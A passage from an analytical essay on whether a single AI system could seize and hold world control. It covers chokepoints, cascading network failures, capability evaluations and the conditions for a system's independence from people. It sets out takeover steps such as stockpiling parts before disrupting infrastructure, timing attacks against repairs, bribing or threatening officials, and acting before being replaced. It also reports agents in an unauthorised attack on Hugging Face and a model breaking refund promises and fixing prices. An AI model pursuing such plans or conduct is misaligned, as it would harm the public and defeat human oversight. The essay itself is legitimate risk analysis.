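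China had therefore used denial to change American policy within weeks. But the change was limited, since Trump still refused to let Nvidia sell China its latest Blackwell chips. China could also repeat the threat. On 9 November 2026, it extended the suspension of the October rules only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) adds that the ban on gallium and the other two minerals will stay suspended until 27 January, although China still forbids exports for American military use. The day after China announced that second extension, Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including a 20% tariff on China.

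Replacing a dominant mineral supplier takes a long time. China supplied 99% of the world's gallium in 2024, the year after its first controls on the metal. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* predicted that Western alternatives would take years to develop. After China held back rare earths during a dispute in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian producer, recycled more and redesigned products to use less. Its dependence on Chinese supplies fell from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade.

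### How one failure becomes many

Disruption can take even less knowledge than denial, and it can be accidental. Farrell and Newman mention that in 2008 a ship's anchor cut two undersea cables off Egypt and shut down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia. Damage can also spread far beyond the part that first breaks, which engineers call a cascade.

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modeled two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each power station is paired with one computer. A station or computer works only while its partner works and it stays connected to the main part of its own network.

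Suppose a storm disables some power stations. The computers that depend on them fail, which cuts other computers off from their network. The stations that rely on any of these computers then fail too, which disables more computers. The cascade ends when a round of failures causes no new ones, or when almost nothing is left working.

In the simplest version, links within each network are random and each node has k of them on average. A single network falls apart when fewer than 1/k of its nodes survive the initial damage. For two interdependent networks, the threshold is about 2.46/k. With four links per node, a single network keeps a large connected part until 75% of its nodes have failed, but the interdependent pair collapses completely if only 39% fail at the start.

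If the storm disables 40% of the stations, the share of nodes still working falls from 60% to 53%, then to 43%, 39% and 36%, and keeps falling until almost none are left. The same damage to a single network would leave 53% working. But if the storm disables only 38% of the stations, the cascade stops with about 37% of the nodes still working. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) also contrasts this sudden collapse with the gradual breakdown of isolated networks.

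Hubs help a single network survive random failures because they hold so many nodes together. In the interdependent model, hubs make the networks more vulnerable to such failures, because a hub may rely on a poorly connected partner that fails early, and the hub then fails with it.

Real networks are usually sturdier than the model's. A control centre may have batteries and two electricity suppliers, and engineers begin repairs while the damage is still spreading. The model explains how a cascade can happen, but we can't use its thresholds to estimate how much damage would bring down an actual country's grid.

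### Three large failures

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days, and CrowdStrike's customers needed about ten days to get 99% of the affected systems running again. The outage was mostly the same fault hitting many identical programs at once, and a controller made of identical copies would face the same danger.

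The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was a cascading failure. Voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high, and generators disconnected to avoid damage. This pushed the voltage higher still, which made more generators disconnect. Within seconds, most of the two countries had no electricity. The lines to France also disconnected, which helped keep the failure from spreading across Europe. Interconnection helped with the recovery, because engineers restarted the grid using power from France and Morocco as well as hydroelectric dams. They had restored nearly all supplies by the next morning, about 16 hours after the blackout began.

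On 12 November 2026, a cascade disrupted Microsoft 365, the company's email and office service. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the disruption to a hidden Windows defect on the servers that connect people to their email. Maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from another service had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its daily peak. When some servers stopped responding, the system automatically sent their traffic to others, overloading them too. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), more than 80% of these servers in North America were unresponsive at the worst point.

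CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports that the Microsoft outage reached 74 countries and territories. British police forces could not receive crime reports online, and a European bond repurchase stopped, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026). The disruption lasted almost 24 hours, partly because waiting traffic overwhelmed the servers each time engineers restarted them, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Microsoft found no permanently lost business emails.

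In all three cases, equipment caused enormous disruption without giving anyone the power to direct the people affected. All three were accidents, as were most of the year's other large cloud failures. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes those other failures mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. Accidents show how quickly engineers can restore even very large networks when nobody is working against them, but they are a poor guide to the worst that could happen, because a hostile system could time its attack and interfere with repairs.

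Companies and governments also learn from such failures. Microsoft plans to divide its servers into smaller zones so that a failure in one is less likely to spread to the others, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). The European Union already requires banks and other financial firms to meet standards for coping with technology failures. These measures make accidents less damaging, and some would also make deliberate disruption harder.

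### Whether denial adds up to direction

Whoever controls many chokepoints might try to direct the world by threatening to close them one after another. The cases of Iran and rare earths suggest that this can work for some demands. But a country will usually refuse a demand if complying would hurt it more than a cut-off would before it found a substitute.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing a mineral would cost a country $20 billion a year and that opening its own mine would take five years. Avoiding the cut-off is worth up to $100 billion to the country. It might cut tariffs to avoid that loss, but it probably wouldn't hand over its government. If it starts building the mine after the first threat and is halfway through when a second one comes, avoiding the cut-off is worth only up to $50 billion.

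Repeated threats therefore tend to become less effective, unless the controller can also stop people from building substitutes. Stopping them would take a lot of surveillance, but mines and chip factories are hard to hide, and the controller wouldn't need to understand the rest of the economy. Its role would be much like that of Bostrom's light-handed enforcer.

The targets in these cases also had alternatives. Iran could sell to Chinese buyers, Japan could buy from an Australian mine, and China could rely on its own engineers. A system that controlled all the important hubs would leave its targets fewer alternatives, so it would probably have more power than these cases suggest.

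Even a system that controlled a chokepoint could use threats more effectively to stop things than to get them done well. A bank is either connected to SWIFT or not, so the controller couldn't use access alone to specify which loans each bank should make. The controller would also have to be able to check whether its demands were met, which is much easier with centrifuges than with scientific research.

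### The cost of using a chokepoint

Closing a chokepoint usually hurts whoever controls it too. American export controls have reduced Nvidia's sales in China, and Antena 3 reports that China's rare-earth exports fell for three months in a row in 2025 before rising by 75% in October. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the European Union removed seven Russian banks from SWIFT in March 2022 but initially spared Sberbank and Gazprombank because EU members were still paying for Russian energy.

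Nye argues that this kind of entanglement discourages states from attacking one another's networks. The argument is convincing when both sides would suffer about equally, as the United States and China might. It is much weaker when one side depends far more on the other; the United States, for example, had little trade with Iran to lose.

Whoever controls a chokepoint can choose whom to deny access, but a cascading failure is harder to aim. The difference between 38% and 40% in Buldyrev's model suggests that it might also be hard to predict where a cascade would stop. A cascade could easily disrupt an AI system that relied on public networks. During Microsoft's outage, for example, the tools that let OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems read customers' Microsoft email returned errors.

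This danger would restrain a system only while it depended on the networks it threatened. Before disrupting them, it could store spare parts, build its own power stations and move its most important work to separate computers. These preparations would be expensive, and people might notice them. But a system that completed them could damage everyone else's infrastructure with much less risk to itself.

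## What AI systems have done on work that crosses domains

To stop depending on other people's networks, an AI system would have to design power stations, persuade suppliers to sell it the parts and coordinate thousands of copies of itself. No AI system has done anything like this, but researchers have tested some on smaller pieces of the work. The results bear on the sceptics' third premise, that no single system can build a model of the world's connected domains and keep it up to date.

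A success in these tests is stronger evidence than a failure, because a success shows that AI can do the task, while a failure may only reflect one model and the tools it had, and a better model may appear within months. Success at one kind of work is also weak evidence of ability at others, since a model can answer questions on more subjects than any person could and still be bad at running a shop.

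### Knowing many subjects

Models do best on breadth of knowledge. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, an article on Stanford University's yearly review of AI, reports that they reached 93% in 2025 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 81.2% for human experts. Leading models also beat human chemists on average in a chemistry test. A single model can now answer hard questions in more fields than anybody could study in a lifetime, so the limits of human specialisation are no longer a good reason to think that no mind could cover the world's domains.

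The same models did much worse on longer tasks that required this knowledge. They scored below 20% at reproducing the results of astrophysics papers. On a set of research tasks based on scientific papers, the best system scored 38.8%, while people with doctorates scored 83.5%. Newer models may have closed some of that gap.

A simpler failure spread online in February 2026. People asked models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and in a test of 53 models, 42 recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. The models' training data surely covered this, but they failed to apply it to a question that seemed to be about distance. Anyone steering connected domains would face this problem constantly, because nobody would point out that a decision about ports would also affect the bread supply.

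### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure called the time horizon to track how well they handle longer tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take when they succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is one half. One can write the curve as

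p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, H is the 50% horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and agents usually finish the ones they can do several times faster than people.

In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique Naam published that November, gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours. If both figures were exact, b, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, would be 1. The model would then succeed at about 94% of one-hour tasks but only 20% of 64-hour tasks, and it would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, but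 the 99% horizon would matter more than the 50% one to a controller that had to get thousands of decisions right without help.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon measure and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best models tested, such as OpenAI's o3, had horizons of around 110 minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the trend may have sped up to a doubling every four months in 2024. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error.

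But when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time, which is hard to do when the model succeeds at nearly every task in the set. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) adds that there are few very long tasks, and that METR more often has to guess how long people would take to do them. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview therefore means that the model exceeded what the test can reliably measure, and it could still be far from managing a month-long project.

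Equal multiples on METR's chart also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who extends the line to months or years has to assume how difficulty rises there, with very little data to go on.

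Rising horizons are evidence that AI systems have learned how software behaves, given Richens and colleagues' theorem about agents that succeed at long plans. But software is unusually easy to learn, because an agent can run a program and see within seconds whether it works. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, including self-driving, but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

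METR published a new set of tests on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added evidence about work that speeds up AI development. The new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker on work that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

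### Research without a marking scheme

A system that controlled the world would often have to decide what problem to work on, with no automatic test for its answer. Research is a fair approximation of this work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two good AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The papers' original authors graded the results.

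The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but they made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the authors rejected both pieces of work. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be hard on an approach that differs from their own. Still, the split between engineering and research matches METR's finding about judgment.

OpenAI's research staff give agents large amounts of real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour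 research tasks* reported that people still had to supervise closely because work that looked finished could contain serious mistakes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents rarely did high-level planning.

Naam argues from such data that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. He calculates that agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while extrapolating METR's chart would give a task length 33 times longer for OpenAI. Part of this gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and an expert who already knows it might be up to ten times faster. Allowing for a tenfold difference still leaves a factor of about three, probably because real work is messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and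 have clear criteria for success. METR itself found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

Results are similar for work outside AI research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried six models on tasks its own staff do. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, although two of the models led its general index of AI capability.

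These shortcomings may not last long if AI is speeding up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks investigating this at Anthropic. Its main finding, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). As of October 2026, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which people were still mainly using as an assistant.

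Outsiders cannot easily check that conclusion. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the speed-up. Even if METR is right, AI developers can score a new model within days, while someone trying to improve their control of a country would get much slower and less reliable feedback.

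### Running a shop

Running even a tiny business involves buying, pricing, bookkeeping and dealing with people, so it is one of the better small tests of work that crosses domains. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model could search for suppliers, set prices, keep notes and talk to customers over the office messaging system. People from Andon Labs restocked the shop.

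The model running the shop was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods. But when a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, it failed to take the profit. It gave discounts to Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all of its customers, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. The shop began with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

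Most of these mistakes were failures to connect information the model already had. It could explain what a profit margin was, and it had the purchase price in its records, but it did not always use the two together when a customer asked for a discount.

In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave them better records, and added another agent as chief executive. The business mostly stopped losing money. The agents were still willing to agree to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price, until an employee mentioned that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. A human shopkeeper might not know that law either, but the models had probably been trained on more legal text than a shopkeeper would have read.

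Andon Labs also built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for months of simulated time. In the original 2025 version, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for one human who tried it once. But in its worst run it sold nothing. Models often went wrong after a small mistake, such as treating an order as delivered before it had arrived. One treated its business as closed and then tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

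Average performance can hide the failures that matter most for lasting control. A system that each year had a 90% chance of doubling its money and a 10% chance of losing everything would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten years.

Later models were steadier. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished a harder version, which simulates a whole year, with about $8,000, though Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make around $63,000. The model also promised refunds it did not pay and arranged to fix prices when competing with other agents. It was better at business and more willing to take advantage of others than earlier models, which would be useful to a system seeking control.

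### Changing people's minds

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations matter because people sometimes tell researchers they have changed their minds but aren't willing to act on it.

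An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), helps explain the effect. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked about political issues with one of 19 models. The more persuasive models tended to include more factual claims in their answers, and more of those claims were false. Tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference. So a persuasive system may not need the detailed understanding of each person that sceptics say it could never have.

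Persuading someone in one conversation falls far short of steering a society. The people in such experiments have agreed to talk, and usually nobody is arguing the other side. The effects also fade. In the British study, around 40% of the change in opinion remained a month later.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one voter in twenty talks to an AI system before an election, that one in ten of these voters switches parties as a result, and that 40% of the switches last until polling day. The system would move 0.2% of voters, which would shift the margin in a two-party race by 0.4 percentage points. That could decide a very close election. But the winner would still have to govern, and voters who chose a party because of one issue might resist its other policies. A rival with a similar system could also cancel the effect.

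Persuasion might be more powerful when aimed at a few well-placed people than at the public. At Plassey, Clive had to win over a commander, not the population of Bengal. The experiments are a poor guide to such cases, because a general asked to stand aside has far more to lose than someone deciding whether to give a few pounds to charity, and he can ask his colleagues for advice. But he can also be bribed or threatened, and a system with money and hacking skills could do both.

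### Many agents working together

Groups of AI agents have often disappointed, so ten thousand copies of a capable model may be less useful than ten thousand capable employees. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) examines records of several popular systems in which agents take roles such as programmer and tester. These groups often did little better than a single agent. The paper sorts the failures into 14 kinds, including agents that ignored one another's messages, withheld information the others needed, or stopped before anyone had checked the work. Clearer roles and better checking helped somewhat but did not solve the problem.

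How much a team of AI agents improves on a single agent seems to depend heavily on how closely the parts of a task are linked. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with several kinds of team across 180 set-ups. On financial analysis, where agents could work on separate parts at the same time, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Errors also spread much further when agents worked without a coordinator.

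This is some of the best evidence from AI for the claim about interconnection. Many copies of an AI system can work well on a problem that divides into separate parts, but when the parts affect one another, the copies spend their effort keeping up with each other. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might need to exchange information, and a thousand agents form almost half a million. A hierarchy reduces the number of exchanges but creates the bottleneck at the top that Bar-Yam describes.

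However, these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, mostly in small teams that researchers had designed. In July 2026, around 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they coordinated on a scale nobody had planned.

That incident is strong evidence that AI agents can act together in large numbers, but breaking into one company is an easy kind of cooperation. Many agents can search for a weakness independently, and only one has to succeed, whereas agents running a railway have to avoid sending two trains onto the same track. The attack also lasted only days. No experiment has tested whether hundreds of agents would keep to a shared goal for years while each dealt with different people and problems.

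### Opponents, mistakes and delays

Most of these tests are also easier than what a controller would face, because few include anyone trying to make the system fail. In late 2025, Wall Street Journal journalists tried to make a version of the Project Vend shop fail. They talked the model into giving away its stock, and when a second agent took over as chief executive, they produced fake documents to show that the board had suspended that agent's powers. The shop lost more than $1,000. The journalists were doing this for fun and without a government's resources, although the model also had little at stake.

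Newer models may be harder to fool, but their opponents would improve too, since they could use their own AI systems to look for weaknesses.

Tests can also be repeated, unlike some of the most important steps in seizing power. METR launches six independent runs of each task. If each run had an even chance of success regardless of the others, at least one would succeed about 98% of the time. In practice, repetition helps less than this. On tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so it would have completed only about two-thirds of them even with unlimited attempts. A system attempting a coup would probably get one attempt, and would not know beforehand which third its task belonged to.

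These tests also reveal little about how AI systems handle long waits for results. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents six days. Vending-Bench covers a simulated year, but the model does not have to wait a year to learn whether a price was too high, and the simulated customers do not change their way of life in the meantime. A controller that reformed a country's farms would have to wait for the results while people changed how they lived. A longer METR horizon would be little evidence that a system could handle this, because it measures how much work a task takes, not how long the results take to appear.

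Physical work is mostly missing as well. People stocked the fridge in Project Vend, and the vending machine in Vending-Bench is simulated. A system could have physical effects without robots by hiring people, as companies do. But it would then need those workers to keep showing up, even after they realized that an AI system was employing them.

### How much of the economy runs through AI

A very capable AI system could do little if nobody had connected it to anything. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited US Census Bureau survey figures showing that the share of American firms reporting AI use had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. Large companies are further ahead. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year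 earlier. The share reporting any effect on profits had stayed at 37%.

AI companies are at the other extreme. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, and the top tenth used at least $23,000. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the agents for three months or, in answer to a separate question, 40% of its staff. An AI system that tried to influence how people build its successors would already have far more access to that work than to most farms or factories.

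The share of firms using AI is a rough measure of its reach, because a firm counts as a user whether its AI drafts holiday notices or approves payments. The number of firms also matters less than which firms use it. A bakery can go back to pen and paper within a day, but a clearing house that had dismissed the people who understood its old system would find it much harder to stop using AI.

Most of today's AI works for customers with competing aims, so the copies of a model do not form a single system. That could change if the copies shared a goal their customers did not know about, or if the model's supplier could give every copy instructions. The supplier would not need to persuade more firms to adopt AI, because the copies would already be working inside its customers' firms.

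## What a system would need to keep control: supplies, allies and time

A company whose AI model already worked inside thousands of firms might gain power fairly easily. To keep that power for fifty years, the system would need spare parts, a way to deal with rivals, and goals that stayed the same as the world around it changed. Researchers can't test this by experiment, so they write step-by-step scenarios of what might happen.

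### What scenarios can show

A good scenario exposes steps that a general argument hides. For example, a system that took over the power grid would also need someone to replace the transformers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out a typical chain of steps in which a hazard involving AI must affect the real world, the effects must spread, attempts to stop them must fail, and people must be unable to recover from the resulting catastrophe. Each step needs its own evidence, because evidence for one doesn't support the whole chain. The paper doesn't estimate how likely any of this is.

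Adding detail to a story makes it easier to imagine but less likely to come true. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people, and others how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. People gave the earthquake story higher estimates, even though any such flood would also be a flood in North America. It is also a mistake to find a flaw in one scenario and conclude that no other scenario could happen.

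Survey questions about the likelihood of losing control of AI are seldom limited to a single system. In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%. The question covered loss of control to one system or to many, as well as a slow decline.

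A 2021 survey by Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett came closer. They asked 75 researchers in AI safety and governance to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to have caused it. In one scenario, a single AI system with hostile goals quickly became capable of dominating the world. The researchers disagreed widely, and no scenario stood out as the most likely. They had chosen to work on the danger, and they answered before most of the systems described in the previous section existed. Neither survey asked whether the system would still be in control fifty years later.

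### What a machine consumes

An AI system runs on chips, which need electricity, cooling and repair. These depend on power stations, factories and mines, nearly all of which need people.

Some shortages would hurt much sooner than others. A data centre that loses its electricity supply can usually run on backup fuel for a few days at most. A shortage of new chips would take years to do as much damage, because the old ones would keep working. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year and none were replaced, a system would still have about half of them after six and a half years, and about a third after ten. A system cut off from the chip factories would therefore have some time to build its own, provided that it still had enough electricity.

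AI also tends to need far more power than a brain. Wu (2022) estimates in a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, that the Go-playing program AlphaGo drew about 164,000 watts in 2016, compared with about 20 for its human opponent. Later programs played better on much less hardware, so the ratio is a poor guide to future systems. But a controller that ran millions of copies would still need many power stations, which are hard to hide and easy to damage.

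Chips are the hardest part to replace. TSMC makes Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan with machines from ASML. Each of ASML's most advanced machines has more than 100,000 parts, including German mirrors and lasers, and the company has about 5,000 suppliers. Japanese firms make most of the light-sensitive chemicals, and South Korean firms make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The consultancy Accenture and the Global Semiconductor Alliance, an industry body, reported in 2020 that each stage of the chip supply chain directly involved firms in 25 countries on average. In 2021, the Boston Consulting Group and the American Semiconductor Industry Association counted more than 50 points in the chain where one region had over 65% of the world market.

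A system that killed these people, or drove them to stop work, would therefore cut off its own supplies. This is a better argument from interconnection than the one about understanding, because it would apply even to a system that understood everything. But it only gives the system a reason to keep the chain working, and the system could still rule the people it depends on.

### People first, robots later

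A system could begin by getting people to work for it, as the British did in India. Most of these workers wouldn't have to be loyal or even know whom they were working for, as long as they were paid. In *The industrial explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson describe three stages of growth once AI can do all mental work. AI systems first direct human workers, which Hadshar and Davidson think could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. In the last stage, very small machines build things on a tiny scale.

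The first two stages answer the argument from dependence. If people are willing to run the factories until robots can replace them, the system will always have one or the other to do the work. Replacing people could also be cheap. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour. The robot would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

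Waiting would also be risky for the system. Its developer might notice what it was doing, or replace it with a newer model, as AI companies now do every few months. Unless the new model had the same goals, the old one would have gained nothing by waiting. The human workers could also refuse to work while the system still needed them, and might do so once they saw what the robots were for.

### How long independence would take

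Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. He asks how fast an economy without human workers could grow, using US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The tables show how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to make more of them. If an automated economy can produce a copy of itself in a year and puts everything it makes into doing so, its output doubles every year.

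That is roughly the rate Binder finds. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Today's economy grows much more slowly, largely because more factories would be useless without more workers, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce.

The first doubling of total output would take longer, at several years, because robots and the machines needed to build more of them are scarce today. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. These periods begin only when AGI arrives, and Binder says nobody knows whether that will be in 2030 or 2050.

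Binder's estimate uses existing production methods, which were designed for human workers. He points out that methods designed for robots would probably be faster. But the tables record purchases in dollars, and one entry can cover thousands of products, so an industry may look well supplied in the tables while its factories are idle because they lack one chemical. The American tables also cover a country that imports its most advanced chip-printing machines, although Binder reports similar growth rates for other rich economies. A system could have plenty of steel and electricity long before it could make a modern chip, especially if some of what TSMC's engineers know had never been written down.

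Binder also argues that a few tasks beyond the reach of automation wouldn't matter much at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. This is a good argument about growth, but it gives weak support to the idea that a system could do without people's cooperation. If the remaining task were repairing chip-making machines, the people who knew how could stop everything else by refusing to work. Freed lorry drivers could learn the job, but it might take them years.

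Robot production today is far below the scale these forecasts require. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts the average doubling time across all types of robot at about three years. Most parts are available, but a shortage of high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into a slow, strong movement, limits production to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. That limit is about 30 times current output, which implies that around 17,000 are made a year now. Growing from 17,000 to 10 million a year takes just over nine doublings, or about 28 years at today's average pace and nine years if output doubled annually. Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years of AGI, because investors would fund production heavily.

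Even on these optimistic assumptions, a new AGI would depend on people for several years, and could easily do so for decades. Binder's calculation also does not account for sabotage, and workers who knew they were building their own replacements might not work at full speed.

### Whether one project can pull ahead

A system that spent years becoming independent would also have to stay ahead of its competitors. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether one AI project could gain such a lead.

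Hanson asked readers whether they would invest in UberTool, an imaginary company that planned to make tools that helped it make better tools, keep them all secret, and eventually take over much of the world economy. Hanson thought investors would be right to refuse, because useful tools depend on many inventions by other people, and one company is unlikely to improve them all faster than everyone else combined. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who invented the mouse, similarly hoped that his team's tools would help it build better ones, but the ideas spread and other companies made most of the money from them.

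Hanson saw the same pattern in larger changes. The countries that industrialised first gained a great deal, but others copied them or traded with them, and no country outgrew all the others combined. He expected an AI's ability to come mostly from a huge stock of knowledge built up by many people, rather than from one brilliant design. If so, a project that shared and traded would usually beat one that worked alone.

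Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had left the brains of the people using them unchanged, whereas an AI that could redesign itself would improve the thing doing the improving. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction died out while each splitting atom caused, on average, slightly less than one other to split, but grew by itself once that average rose slightly above one. He also doubted that AI projects could trade much of what their systems had learned, because the systems would be too different inside.

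Yudkowsky and Hanson could both cite later events as evidence. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go without studying human games, and after three days it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple general method could replace much accumulated knowledge. But language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, as Hanson might have expected, and several companies built good ones soon after one another. DeepSeek did so with fewer and weaker chips than its American rivals had. So far, ideas in AI have leaked quickly, although that might change if AI systems did most of the research inside one company.

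A lead of the same length can become more valuable as progress speeds up. If two companies' systems double in some useful ability every four months, and one company is six months ahead, its system is about 2.8 times as capable. If both speed up until they double every month, the same six months makes the leader's system 64 times as capable. Binder notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles annually means four times the production. Hanson's argument therefore depends on ideas spreading faster as research speeds up, which may not happen if copying a rival's design still takes six months of building new data centres.

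Size matters as well as speed. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. A country that produced a fifth of the world's output and doubled it every year would overtake all the others combined in just over two years, if they kept growing at 3%. This calculation leaves out the slow start Binder describes and assumes that the others would neither copy the technology nor bomb the factories.

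Wu adds that a rival doesn't have to match the leader, because stopping someone from ruling the world is easier than ruling it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not gain control of the world. But that outcome depended on its leaders' choices, since they mostly didn't try to use the monopoly for conquest, and a system with different goals might have tried.

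Hanson's case is still one of the better versions of the interconnection claim. He argues that inventors depend on one another too much for any one of them to get far ahead of the rest, which anyone can check by watching how quickly new methods spread. But his argument would still hold if AI systems had all the power, as long as there were several of them.

### Bargains between machines

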